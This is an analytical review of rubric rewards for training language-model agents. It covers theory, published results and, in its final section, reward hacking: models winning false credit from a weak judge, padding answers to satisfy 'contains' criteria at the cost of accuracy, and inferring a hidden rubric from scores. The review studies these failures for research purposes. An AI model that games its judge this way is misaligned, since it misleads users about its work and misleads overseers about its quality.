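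Whether a statistical correction helps depends on where the judge's errors fall. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) corrupted judges' marks and compared a plain criterion score with a corrected reward based on a method from educational testing. The corrected reward did better in all 19 test settings when the errors fell on 30% of the criteria, but worse in all 19 when the judge was lenient towards longer responses. This is probably because leniency towards a whole response raises many of its marks together, just as higher quality would.

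A trainer can measure the correlation from the results of the test described earlier, which is run before training. For each pair of criteria, the trainer can check whether the judge's errors on the two tend to occur in the same episodes.

### What partial credit costs

Averaging also introduces an error that adding more criteria can't remove. If success means meeting every criterion, an episode that meets 11 of 12 has failed and should score 0, but averaging gives it 0.92 even when the judge is right about every criterion. Dash and colleagues call this excess the relaxation gap, Δ. It equals the share of criteria met if the episode misses any of them, and 0 if it meets them all.

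Their theorem compares two rewards, the checklist average and a single verdict, with an ideal reward that is 1 for a complete episode and 0 for any other. The comparison uses the mean squared error of the training updates each reward produces. For any one episode, this error depends only on how far the reward is from the ideal, and it equals the variance plus the square of the average error.

Let *p* be the probability that the single verdict accepts a complete episode, and *q* the probability that it rejects an incomplete one. For the checklist, *p*′ is the probability that the judge passes a criterion the episode meets, and *q*′ the probability that it fails one the episode doesn't meet. If the errors are independent, the checklist is guaranteed to be at least as accurate in two cases:

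- The episode is complete, and *p*′ is at least as high as *p*.
- The episode is incomplete, and

$$\bigl(1-q'+(p'+q'-1)\,\Delta\bigr)^2+\frac{1}{4K}\;\le\;1-q$$

The part in large brackets is the episode's average checklist score, and its variance is at most 1/(4*K*). The right side is the single verdict's error. The verdict is off by 1 whenever it accepts an incomplete episode, which happens with probability 1 − *q*.

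Suppose the judge gets each criterion right 90% of the time, whether or not the episode meets it. An incomplete episode that meets 2 of 12 criteria has a Δ of 0.167 and an average score of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.167 = 0.233. Squaring the average score and adding 0.021 gives 0.075, so the guarantee holds as long as the single verdict rejects incomplete episodes at most 92.5% of the time.

| Criteria met | Average checklist score | Checklist guaranteed at least as accurate if *q* is at most | Checklist certainly less accurate if *q* is above |
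|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 12 | 0.23 | 92.5% | 94.6% |
| 6 of 12 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 75.0% |
| 9 of 12 | 0.70 | 48.9% | 51.0% |
| 11 of 12 | 0.83 | 28.5% | 30.6% |

The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the checklist may still be more accurate when they don't hold. For complete episodes, the theorem guarantees an advantage only if the single verdict accepts at most 90% of them, but the 12 criteria are more accurate until it accepts more than 98%. For incomplete episodes, the checklist can stay more accurate only slightly beyond the theorem's conditions. Dash and colleagues also prove that the checklist is less accurate whenever the squared average score alone exceeds 1 − *q*. The last column gives this limit, which adding criteria cannot change.

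Correlated errors matter less here than partial credit. For the episode that meets 11 of 12 criteria, the exact break-even value of *q* is 29.8% with independent errors and 25.7% with a correlation of 0.5. In both cases, a single verdict that wrongly accepts most incomplete episodes would still count as more accurate than the checklist. This comparison depends on treating an episode that meets 11 criteria as no better than one that meets none.

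### Is strict success the right target?

Dash and colleagues chose strict success as the ideal because their evaluation is pass/fail. That standard suits the hotel booking, where a missing room preference means the agent didn't do the job. But many agent tasks have degrees of success. Someone who asks for five Reddit threads and gets three accurate ones still has something useful, so part of what the theorem counts as error is credit the agent deserves. However, the share of criteria met may not be the right amount of credit, as the earlier example of good threads for the wrong game showed.

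Partial credit gives GRPO something to compare when every episode in a group fails. Bhattarai and colleagues consider this useful early in training, when most attempts are imperfect.

The theorem also differs from GRPO in treating a judge's constant leniency as an error, because it uses a fixed baseline for rewards. GRPO subtracts constant leniency out, as in the earlier analysis of ATLAS's judge.

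For GRPO, it is therefore more useful to compare the gap between two episodes' average rewards with the noise in those rewards. With 12 criteria, 90% accuracy and independent errors, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.087. An episode that meets 2 criteria and one that meets 11 have average rewards 0.6 apart, about seven times that standard deviation. A single strict verdict would give both the same average reward, because both fail.

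Episodes that meet 11 and 12 criteria differ by only 0.067 in average score, which is less than the noise in a single score. A single overall verdict could separate them equally well if it were right 68% of the time. If the checklist errors had a correlation of 0.5, 57.5% would be enough. Separate criteria therefore help distinguish poor episodes from decent ones, but work badly for distinguishing nearly complete episodes from complete ones. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that rubrics become less able to separate good answers from excellent ones.

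One way to widen this gap is to reward only episodes that pass every criterion, but a complete episode then earns the reward only if the judge marks every criterion correctly. With 12 criteria and 90% accuracy on each, that would happen only 28% of the time.

Even so, this all-or-nothing reward worked better overall in *AdvancedIF* (2025), which trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. The paper counted a response as successful only if it met every criterion. The model succeeded on 51.4% of prompts before this training, 53.6% after training with partial credit for the share of criteria met, and 58.1% after training with the all-or-nothing reward. But partial credit did better on multi-turn conversations where earlier instructions still applied, reaching 64.4% compared with 56.4% for all-or-nothing.

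Another option is to train on one criterion at a time, as in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), where the judge compares two responses on a single target criterion. According to the paper's informal analysis, an overall comparison dilutes the information about each of *K* equally weighted criteria by a factor of about *K*², or 144 for 12 criteria. A similar calculation gives a factor of *K* for the average of *K* independent marks, but that advantage disappears as the errors become fully correlated.

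### What happened in training

To test the theory, Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B on prompts whose constraints a program could check, although the Soft-RLVR runs used only an LLM judge. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, most of which had five to eight items. These are the IFEval scores after training, which lasted 500 steps in the checklist runs:

| Training reward | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
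|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole response | 80.80 | **85.58** |
| Share of checklist items met | **84.20** | 85.00 |

The starting model scored 73.89, so the checklist reward added up to 11.1 points. Training with the program as judge raised the score to 88.92. The checklist beat the single verdict by 3.4 points with the smaller judge but trailed it by 0.6 points with the larger one. This fits the prediction that splitting a verdict helps most when the verdict is noisy. However, with 541 test prompts, each score has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, and Dash and colleagues report only the result from the best learning rate for each setting. The 0.6-point difference is too small to interpret, and even the 3.4-point difference could partly be luck.

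The judges' measured accuracy also supports the theory, with some reservations. The smaller judge accepted 48% of the responses that met every constraint when it gave a single verdict, but it recognised 87% of the individual constraints that responses met. For the larger judge, the figures were 55% and 86%. This gap is partly because the program checks only form, while a judge giving a single verdict may also consider content. If the user asks for two science fiction books, for instance, the judge might reject *1984* as political fiction. The single verdict may therefore be a better training signal than these figures suggest.

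Dash and colleagues report that in 81.5% of responses, partial credit introduced little enough bias to satisfy a simpler version of their condition. But with the measured accuracies, an incomplete response satisfies this version only if it meets fewer than one in ten of its constraints. The 81.5% must therefore consist almost entirely of complete responses and total failures. It excludes the nearly complete attempts, where partial credit does the most harm.

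In the earlier comparison of checklist sources, better checklists and better judges both helped. In those shorter, 200-step runs, training with the program as judge reached 87.20, only about 0.6 points more than training with the larger judge and exact checklists.

All of this evidence comes from instruction-following tests in which the model wrote single replies without tools and the prompts stated the constraints outright. In an agent episode, several criteria often depend on the same tool output, so the judge's errors are probably more correlated across criteria. The user may also leave some requirements unstated, which makes an accurate checklist harder to write.

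## Measured results against single-score rewards

If the theory in the previous section is right, separate criteria should help most when the judge is unreliable and most episodes fall far short of completing the task. Small agents on hard tool-use tasks meet both conditions, so rubric rewards should beat single scores there. Few studies have tested this directly, and most published gains from rubric rewards come from comparisons that also changed something else.

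### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To measure the effect of a rubric, a researcher trains two copies of one model and changes only the reward. Both copies need the same tasks, the same number of training steps and the same judge, since a more accurate judge can improve training under either reward. The evaluator should be a different model from the judge, or preferably a program. Otherwise the test partly measures how well the agent has learned that judge's preferences.

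If the rubric writer has seen a correct answer, the rubric gives the judge part of that answer, so the single-score judge should get the answer too. Each version of the reward also needs several training runs, because runs with the same reward can end with different scores.

These conditions are hard to meet all at once. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a study of coding agents, keeps an existing system's training configuration and changes only the reward and the point at which training episodes stop, so any difference in the results could still come from either change.

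### How ATLAS was tested

*Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* comes closest to a fair comparison for agents that use tools. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than 1,000 tasks for 28 tool servers with 257 tools in total. The researchers kept the tasks that o4-mini rated as solvable and useful, had the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 attempt them, and dropped those on which it did badly. This left 304 training tasks. Just over half are hard, meaning they have six or more distinct requirements.

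The agents were two small Qwen models, with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model four times, once for every combination of reward (a single score or a rubric) and judge (GPT-4o or Qwen3-30B). The other published training settings were the same for every run. The number of training steps isn't published, so readers have to assume that it was the same too.

The evaluator, o4-mini, had not judged any training episodes. It gave each test episode separate scores out of 10 for task fulfilment, grounding, tool choice and parameter accuracy. It was prompted to score strictly, with an average of around 4 or 5. In the prompt's examples, an agent that completes 8 of 20 requirements gets a 4 and one that completes 12 gets a 6, so each point represents about a tenth of the requirements.

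Two features of the design may favour the rubric. The rubric's criteria fall into the same four categories that the evaluator scores, so rubric training rewards what the test measures. The ATLAS paper also prints the prompt for the rubric judge but not the one for the single-score judge, and a vague single-score prompt would have made the baseline easy to beat.

### Task fulfilment in ATLAS

In the paper's main comparison, the 4B agent reached 3.25 when trained with single scores from GPT-4o and 3.87 when trained with rubric scores from Qwen3-30B. The paper describes this as an improvement of up to 20%, but the comparison changes both the judge and the type of reward.

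The benefit of the rubric depends heavily on the judge. The rubric adds 0.18 to the score when GPT-4o is the judge and 0.75 when Qwen3-30B is. Switching from GPT-4o to Qwen3-30B lowers the score by 0.13 without the rubric but raises it by 0.44 with the rubric.

The table shows every comparison in which the judge stayed the same. The agents had trained on the familiar servers, while the second test set includes 11 new ones.

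| Agent | Test servers | Training judge | Untrained | Single score | Rubric | Gain from rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Familiar | GPT-4o | 2.73 | 3.25 | 3.43 | +0.18 |
| 4B | Familiar | Qwen3-30B | 2.73 | 3.12 | 3.87 | +0.75 |
| 7B | Familiar | GPT-4o | 2.33 | 3.02 | 3.13 | +0.11 |
| 7B | Familiar | Qwen3-30B | 2.33 | 2.84 | 3.18 | +0.34 |
| 4B | Some new | GPT-4o | 3.16 | 3.64 | 3.91 | +0.27 |
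| 4B | Some new | Qwen3-30B | 3.16 | 3.09 | 4.12 | +1.03 |
| 7B | Some new | GPT-4o | 2.82 | 2.94 | 3.52 | +0.58 |
| 7B | Some new | Qwen3-30B | 2.82 | 3.03 | 3.46 | +0.43 |

The rubric reward did better than the single-score reward in all eight rows. The same agents took both tests, so the eight results are not independent. There are only four pairs of training runs, and if the reward made no difference, the rubric would win all four one time in 16.

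The average gain was 0.29 points with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.64 with Qwen3-30B. The theory predicts this difference if Qwen3-30B judges whole episodes less reliably than GPT-4o. Dash and colleagues' checklists also helped more with the smaller of their two judges.

Some of the individual gains are too small to mean much. For the 4B agent trained on Qwen3-30B's single scores, the table gives a score of 3.12 on the familiar servers, but the appendix gives 3.26, which would reduce the gain from 0.75 to 0.61. This unexplained difference of 0.14 is larger than the smallest gain in the table. The choice of test tasks also adds uncertainty. The ATLAS paper doesn't report how much scores vary from task to task, but if the standard deviation were 2 points, an average over 104 tasks would have a standard error of about 0.2.

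The largest gain, 1.03, is partly due to a weak baseline. It is measured against the 4B agent trained on Qwen3-30B's single scores, which did slightly worse than the untrained model on the test with new servers. The gain over the better single-score agent, which was trained with GPT-4o as the judge, is 0.48.

The test on new servers shows that the rubric's advantage isn't confined to the servers used in training. Scores are mostly higher on the new servers than on the familiar ones, but only 12 of the 100 tasks on new servers are hard, compared with all 104 on familiar servers. The scores therefore don't establish that agents handle new servers as well as familiar ones.

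The rubric agents scored higher but did not always take more turns. On the test with new servers, the 4B agent with Qwen3-30B as judge averaged 15 turns after rubric training and 21 after single-score training. With GPT-4o as judge, the averages were 13 and 12.

### Does the gain depend on how the agent loads tools?

In the comparisons above, the agent opens one server at a time and sees full descriptions of all the tools on that server. The researchers also tested 4B agents that first see only the tools' names and then load the descriptions they need. With Qwen3-30B as judge, these agents scored 3.48 on the familiar servers after single-score training and 4.03 after rubric training.

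When these agents called tools by writing programs, the score rose by only 0.24, from 3.91 to 4.15. It is unclear how reliable the 4.15 is. The researchers write in one passage that they had not yet applied rubric rewards to agents that write programs, because concrete criteria for code are hard to define, but the results table and a later passage report 4.15 for such an agent trained with them.

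Even without that figure, the results show how the rubric's effect compares with that of a change to how the agent works. Letting the agent write programs, with the same single-score reward, raised its score from 3.48 to 3.91, almost as large a gain as switching to the rubric reward produced.

### What happened to grounding

The paper's main text discusses task fulfilment and reports the evaluator's other three scores only in the appendix. Most of those scores also rose under the rubric when GPT-4o was the judge, but most fell when the judge was Qwen3-30B. The table shows the change from single-score to rubric training. Its last column averages the changes in all four scores, using the appendix's 3.26 for the disputed baseline.

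| Agent | Test servers | Training judge | Grounding | Tool choice | Parameter accuracy | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Familiar | GPT-4o | +0.06 | +0.44 | +0.60 | +0.32 |
| 7B | Familiar | GPT-4o | +0.17 | +0.02 | +0.46 | +0.19 |
| 4B | Some new | GPT-4o | −0.27 | +0.18 | −0.47 | −0.07 |
| 7B | Some new | GPT-4o | +0.53 | +0.09 | +0.21 | +0.35 |
| 4B | Familiar | Qwen3-30B | **−1.61** | −0.28 | −0.36 | −0.41 |
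| 7B | Familiar | Qwen3-30B | **−1.23** | −0.76 | −0.19 | −0.46 |
| 4B | Some new | Qwen3-30B | −0.23 | +0.37 | +0.40 | +0.39 |
| 7B | Some new | Qwen3-30B | −0.63 | −0.40 | +0.07 | −0.13 |

The largest drop is for the 4B agent on the familiar servers, where rubric training with Qwen3-30B also gave the paper's headline score of 3.87 for task fulfilment. The agent scored 5.62 for grounding after single-score training with Qwen3-30B and 4.01 after rubric training. For parameter accuracy, it scored 6.37 and 6.01. On the evaluator's scale, the grounding scores mean that tool outputs fully supported about 56% of the agent's claims after single-score training and 40% after rubric training. The untrained agent scored 4.49 for grounding, so rubric training made its grounding worse.

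The rubric agent completes about 6 percentage points more of the requirements, but a larger share of what it tells the user has no support. That could make it a worse choice for the person preparing a livestream, who asked for real numbers and not guesses.

One possible reason is that an agent that attempts more of the request makes more claims, and some of the extra ones are unsupported. The rubrics encourage this by giving task fulfilment the most weight. But the agents trained with GPT-4o as the judge used the same rubrics, and their grounding mostly rose. So the judge probably played a part, perhaps because Qwen3-30B missed unsupported claims when it had to return 12 marks at once without giving reasons.

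The baseline may also be unusual. On the familiar servers, the agents trained on Qwen3-30B's single scores were much better grounded than any of the other agents of the same size. Something about that judge and prompt may have rewarded careful claims, but nobody can tell what it was without the prompt.

### Is rubric training more stable?

*Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* says that rubric rewards make training more stable as well as more effective, but its results don't test this. The published training curves compare three ways of loading and calling tools, not a rubric with a single score. The final scores can't show whether a run improved steadily, swung up and down, or peaked early.

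The paper doesn't report repeated runs, so we can't tell whether the rubric makes results more consistent from one run to the next. The variance argument makes this plausible if the judge's errors on different criteria are mostly independent. It is just as uncertain whether the rubric speeds up learning, because a higher final score doesn't show that the agent reached any particular level sooner.

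### Rubrics as Rewards: how much comes from the reference answer?

The cleanest comparison uses written answers rather than agent tasks. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge throughout and changed only the judge's input. In the baseline, the judge received the prompt and the response and gave one rating from 1 to 10. In their best rubric method, it also received the criteria for that prompt and gave one rating on the same scale. The rubric raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms, and accuracy on the science questions in GPQA Diamond by up to 7%.

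The models that wrote these criteria had seen a reference answer, but the baseline judge had not. The researchers therefore included a second baseline whose judge could compare the response with the reference answer. The rubric consistently outperformed this baseline, but by a small margin.

Gunjal and colleagues ran another experiment that helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. In every version, the judge returned a single rating.

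| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |

The best rubric added 12.0 points to the plain single score, but a reference answer alone added 7.8, so the rubric's gain over a judge with the same information was 4.2 points. Agent tasks usually have no reference answer. The relevant comparison for those tasks is between the first and third rows, where the rubric added 8.1 points. This is probably the best evidence that writing down criteria can help even when the only knowledge about the right answer comes from the model that writes them.

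The last row is also evidence on whether experts need to write the rubrics. Training on the physicians' criteria gave about the same result as training on criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer. The 1.1-point difference is too small to favour either.

These results don't support the variance argument, because the judge didn't mark the criteria separately. In other tests, where it did and code combined the marks with fixed weights, the results were somewhat lower overall. The improvement must therefore come mainly from telling the judge what to look for. The reward also worked less well when Gunjal and colleagues used the same general criteria for every prompt, such as whether the response was concise, than when they used criteria written for each prompt.

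The HealthBench test resembles the training reward, a weakness that ATLAS avoids. Both use rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini graded both the HealthBench answers and the training responses. GPQA Diamond is more independent because its questions are multiple choice. The researchers repeated that test ten times per model, which measures variation between test runs but not between training runs.

### Larger gains over weaker baselines

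Several agent studies report bigger improvements than ATLAS, but none of them trained an agent on single scores for comparison. They show only that training with a rubric reward can work.

CM2 (Zhang et al.) compared reinforcement learning on checklist rewards with ordinary finetuning on the same 8,000 recorded conversations. Both methods started from an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate 8,000 other conversations. The tests cover customer service (τ²-Bench), function calling and web search (the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, BFCL), and conversations that require several tools (ToolSandbox).

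| Test | Before | More imitation | Checklist rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 18.6 | 18.4 | 26.8 |
| BFCL, several turns | 19.4 | 26.8 | 36.5 |
| BFCL, web search | 14.0 | 13.5 | 27.5 |
| ToolSandbox | 56.2 | 55.3 | 68.2 |

The abstract gives the gains over imitation as 8, 10 and 12 points. These gains include everything reinforcement learning contributes, such as practice on the agent's own mistakes. The baseline was also weak, since more imitation training improved only one of the four scores. A single-score reward might have produced much of the same gain.

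A second CM2 experiment used an 8B reasoning model and 5,000 synthetic tasks modelled on τ²-Bench. Imitation raised the model's average score from 32.0 to 32.8, while checklist rewards raised it to 41.4. On the telephone-company tasks, whose tools were not in the training data, the model scored 23.7 with imitation and 37.0 with checklist rewards. The agent trained with checklist rewards seems to have learned something more general than how to use particular tools.

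CM2's training curves compare credit-assignment methods and group sizes, so they don't show whether training with a single overall score would have been less stable than training with a checklist.

SynthAgent's experiments test the reward even less directly. Lyu and colleagues compared their agents with models trained on Tool-Star, an open dataset of maths and search problems. The 8B agent averaged 42.9 over seven sets of tool-use tasks, against 31.7 for its Tool-Star counterpart, and the 14B agent averaged 46.3 against 35.7. The two kinds of training differed in tasks, tools and environments as well as rewards.

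Their ablations, in which they removed parts of the method one at a time, suggest that the tasks did much of the work. These are the scores for the 8B model:

| Training | Airline | Telecom | Retail | BFCL, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
| Maths and search problems only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| Tool-use tasks added, with all details in the request | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
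| Tool-use tasks added, with details held back | **34.5** | **38.2** | **57.2** | **42.6** |

Adding tool-use tasks helped when the agent had to ask the user for missing information, but made almost no difference when the request already contained every detail. Lyu and colleagues didn't test a version with a single score in place of the rubric, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the rubric.

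They also had the judge score episodes from 100 tasks six times at several points in training, and its scores became more consistent as the agent improved. They credit the rubric, but they report no such test for a judge without one. The scores may simply have become more consistent because a judge has less room to vary when an episode clearly meets nearly every criterion, which happens more often late in training.

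Mehta and colleagues trained the largest agent, GLM 4.6, which has 355 billion parameters, for one pass through the tasks in CoreCraft, a simulated company where agents handle customer support. GPT-5-mini judged the agent's work against expert-written rubrics. After training, the agent met every criterion on 36.8% of held-out tasks, up from 25.4%.

The comparison is with the untrained model, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the rubric rather than from training in general. It is better evidence that the gains extend beyond the original rubrics, because the agent also improved on three outside tests that use their own graders. Its score rose from 91.0% to 95.5% on calling several functions at once, from 68.7% to 76.1% on retail customer service, and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, which has 108 long tasks in varied software. The share of Toolathlon tasks it solved in all three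 attempts rose from 9.3% to 17.6%.

None of these studies compares rubrics with single scores on objectively graded tests. ATLAS makes the comparison but relies on another language model to evaluate the agents. CM2, SynthAgent and CoreCraft include tests with more objective grading, but they don't test an agent trained with a single-score reward.

### Rubrics added to unit tests

For software agents, the usual baseline is an automatic verifier. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, asked whether a rubric can add anything to unit tests. They didn't use the rubric score as a reward in reinforcement learning. They used it to choose the episodes on which the model trained:

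1. At each step, the agent proposes three or five possible actions.
2. A judge scores each action from 0 to 4 on four equally weighted criteria: following a set workflow, gaining useful information, building on earlier findings and avoiding errors.
3. The agent carries out the action with the highest total.
4. The researchers keep the finished episode only if the code passes its unit tests.
5. They finetune the model on 500 such episodes.

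In the baseline, the agent worked without the judge, and the researchers kept episodes that passed the tests. They evaluated the trained models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Training episodes | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.0% |
| Passed the unit tests | 36.6% |
| Also chosen by rubric, three actions per step | 39.3% |
| Also chosen by rubric, five actions per step | **42.6%** |
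| Also chosen by rubric, three continuations of seven steps | 40.2% |
| Also chosen by rubric, three continuations of five steps | 40.5% |

The best rubric version solved 6.0 percentage points more issues than the baseline. With 500 issues, that gain is about twice the standard error of the difference, but the 2.7-point gain from three actions per step could easily be chance. With five actions per step, the share of episodes containing an avoidable error also fell from 32.7% to 27.8%, and average episode length fell from 35.2 turns to 32.0.

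However, the judge could see the correct fix for each issue, so it could steer the agent towards the right files, which the baseline could not do. The rubric version also had several actions to choose from at each step. A fair control would give a single-score judge the same fixes and the same number of actions to choose from. Without that control, the 6.0 points can't be credited to the criteria.

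Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger starting model that solved 48.0% of the issues. Training on episodes that passed the tests lowered this to 46.8%, which they attributed to normal fluctuation, and adding the rubric raised it to 50.6%. The judge solved only 43% of the issues on its own, so it helped an agent better than itself, though it could see the answer when grading.

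A single score can improve on unit tests too. *SWE-RM* (2025) introduces a reward model that scores a software episode without running tests. Using it in reinforcement learning raised the share of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified by 3 percentage points compared with rewards from tests alone. In DRACO's AppWorld experiment, fixed criteria did about as well as unit tests. So far there is little evidence that software agents need separate criteria to benefit from a judge.

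### The experiment that is still missing

A better test would extend the ATLAS comparison by using the same judge for three rewards. For the first, the judge would give a single score without a rubric. For the second, it would read the rubric but still give a single score, as in the best method of Gunjal and colleagues. For the third, it would mark every criterion, and code would combine the marks. Comparing the first two rewards would show the effect of the written criteria, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of marking each criterion separately.

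Each version would need several runs. If repeated runs of the same version varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on the ATLAS scale, five runs of each would give a standard error of 0.19 for the difference between two versions. That would be enough to confirm an effect as large as the average gain with Qwen3-30B (0.64), but not one as small as the average gain with GPT-4o (0.29). Saving the agent at regular intervals and testing each saved copy would also answer the questions about stability and learning speed with little extra work.

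The table sets out what the existing studies compared. Gains are in percentage points or benchmark points unless it says otherwise.

| Study | Agent? | Baseline | Same judge? | Gain | Evidence on stability | Evidence on learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (ATLAS) | Yes | Single score | Yes, with two judges | 0.11 to 1.03 out of 10 for fulfilment; grounding often fell | Claimed, but no curves or repeated runs compare the rewards | None |
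| Gunjal and colleagues | No, written answers | Single rating, without or with a reference answer | Yes | 12.0 or 4.2 on HealthBench prompts | Rubrics reduced differences between judge sizes | Final scores only |
| Zhang and colleagues (CM2) | Yes | Imitation of the same conversations | Baseline has no judge | 8.4 to 14.0 | Curves compare credit levels, not rewards | Same curves |
| Lyu and colleagues (SynthAgent) | Yes | Training on other tasks | No | 11.2 (8B), 10.6 (14B) | Judge grew more consistent; no test without a rubric | None for the reward |
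| Huang and colleagues | Yes, software | Episodes that passed unit tests | Baseline has no judge | 2.7 to 6.0 | None | None |
| Mehta and colleagues (CoreCraft) | Yes | Untrained model | Baseline has no judge | 11.4 on held-out tasks | None for training | None |

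## How agents learn to satisfy the rubric without doing the task

An agent's rubric score can rise even when its work gets no better. The judge may credit criteria that the agent didn't meet, or the agent may meet every criterion in a rubric that leaves out something the user needs. Both are reward hacking, but a more accurate judge helps only with the first, because it can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

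The most detailed measurements come from studies of models that write single answers to medical and science questions. There is less evidence on agents, and most of it is qualitative.

### When the judge gives false credit

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges and picked a weak one, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. In their main experiment, from May 2026, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each judge, once on medical prompts and once on science prompts. Within each field, only the judge differed. Every 25 steps, the model answered 300 held-out prompts. The training judge and a panel of three frontier models both graded these answers, but the panel's grades had no effect on training.

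When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the reward it gave the model kept rising almost to the end of training, but the panel's reward stopped rising earlier. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and then levelled off. When GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge, the two rewards stayed close together.

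To see what the model was learning at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. It looks only at new credit, meaning criteria that the training judge passes at one checkpoint but failed at the checkpoint before. The rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}$$

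Here *N* is 1 if the training judge newly credits criterion *k* on prompt *i*, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria, weighted 10, 6 and 4, and the whole panel rejects only the one weighted 6. The exploitation rate is then 6/20, or 30%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

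A rising rate is not proof of hacking by itself. Once real improvement slows down, fewer of the new credits are genuine, so the judge's chance errors make up a larger share of them. The other measures rule out that harmless explanation. The panel's reward fell in medicine, and the late drop in the HealthBench score cancelled about a fifth of what the model had gained. (The paper's text gives a quarter, but its table of scores gives 19%.)

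Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), another group that included Scale AI researchers, saw the same pattern with newer models. In *Rubric Dropout*, they trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers every 20 steps. On a hard subset of HealthBench, the GPT-4o-mini score rose to 72%, while the Claude score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the Claude score fell 22 points from its peak.

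### Three recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of false credit from their four main runs. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the explanations from both sides and wrote a sentence on what the training judge had failed to enforce. Nearly all the sentences fell into three groups. The agent examples in this table are invented, because the original cases all concern written answers.

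| Error | Share | Constructed agent example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a bundled criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for each thread's title, comment count and link. The agent gives titles and links only, and still passes. |
| The judge assumes something that isn't there | 34.6% | The criterion requires the agent to read the booking again after changing it. The agent changes it and reports success, and the judge assumes that it checked. |
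| The judge accepts a loose match with the topic | 29.4% | The criterion requires the top game in a current Steam chart. The agent takes a name from an old article about best-selling games, and still passes. |

The judge made the errors with bundled criteria even though the grading prompt included an instruction to fail a criterion if any part was missing, except where the parts were only examples.

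GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but false credit was split among the three errors in nearly the same proportions for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. A stronger judge seems to make the same mistakes less often. A trainer who samples false credits early in a run should therefore see the kinds of error that will matter later.

### When the rubric leaves something out

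Mahmoud and colleagues then had the three panel models compare the original model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel models saw each pair of answers in both orders, with the rubric and again without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it.

These are the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

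| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, these "contains" criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while those penalising errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the "contains" criteria to meeting 42.5%, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the other criteria. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

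Longer answers contained more false statements, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed as answers met more of the "contains" criteria. The model seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

The comparison without a rubric was not entirely neutral, because the judges were prompted to give a separate score for conciseness and to score a long list with several errors lower than a short, accurate answer. Without that instruction, they might have preferred the original model less strongly.

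*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports the result for medicine but not for every field. Two judges from different model families compared answers from trained and untrained models in three training runs, without a rubric. On clinical consultations, one judge preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs, and the other preferred it in nearly all of them. The judges disagreed about science, and both preferred the trained model for dialogue and writing, so length alone doesn't determine which answer is better. A rubric that rewards extra content does the most harm where a false or distracting sentence has serious consequences. An agent reporting prices or bookings is probably closer to the clinical case.

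### Learning a rubric from its scores

The model never saw the rubric in any of these experiments, only the rewards, but a model can learn a great deal about a rubric from rewards alone.

Fulcrum Research tested this directly in June 2026. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues), an agent writes instructions for a second model, which writes poems. A judge scores the poems against a hidden rubric, and the agent revises its instructions using only the poems and their scores. Each of the five rubrics imitated a different poet's taste. The agents generally did better when they were allowed more scores.

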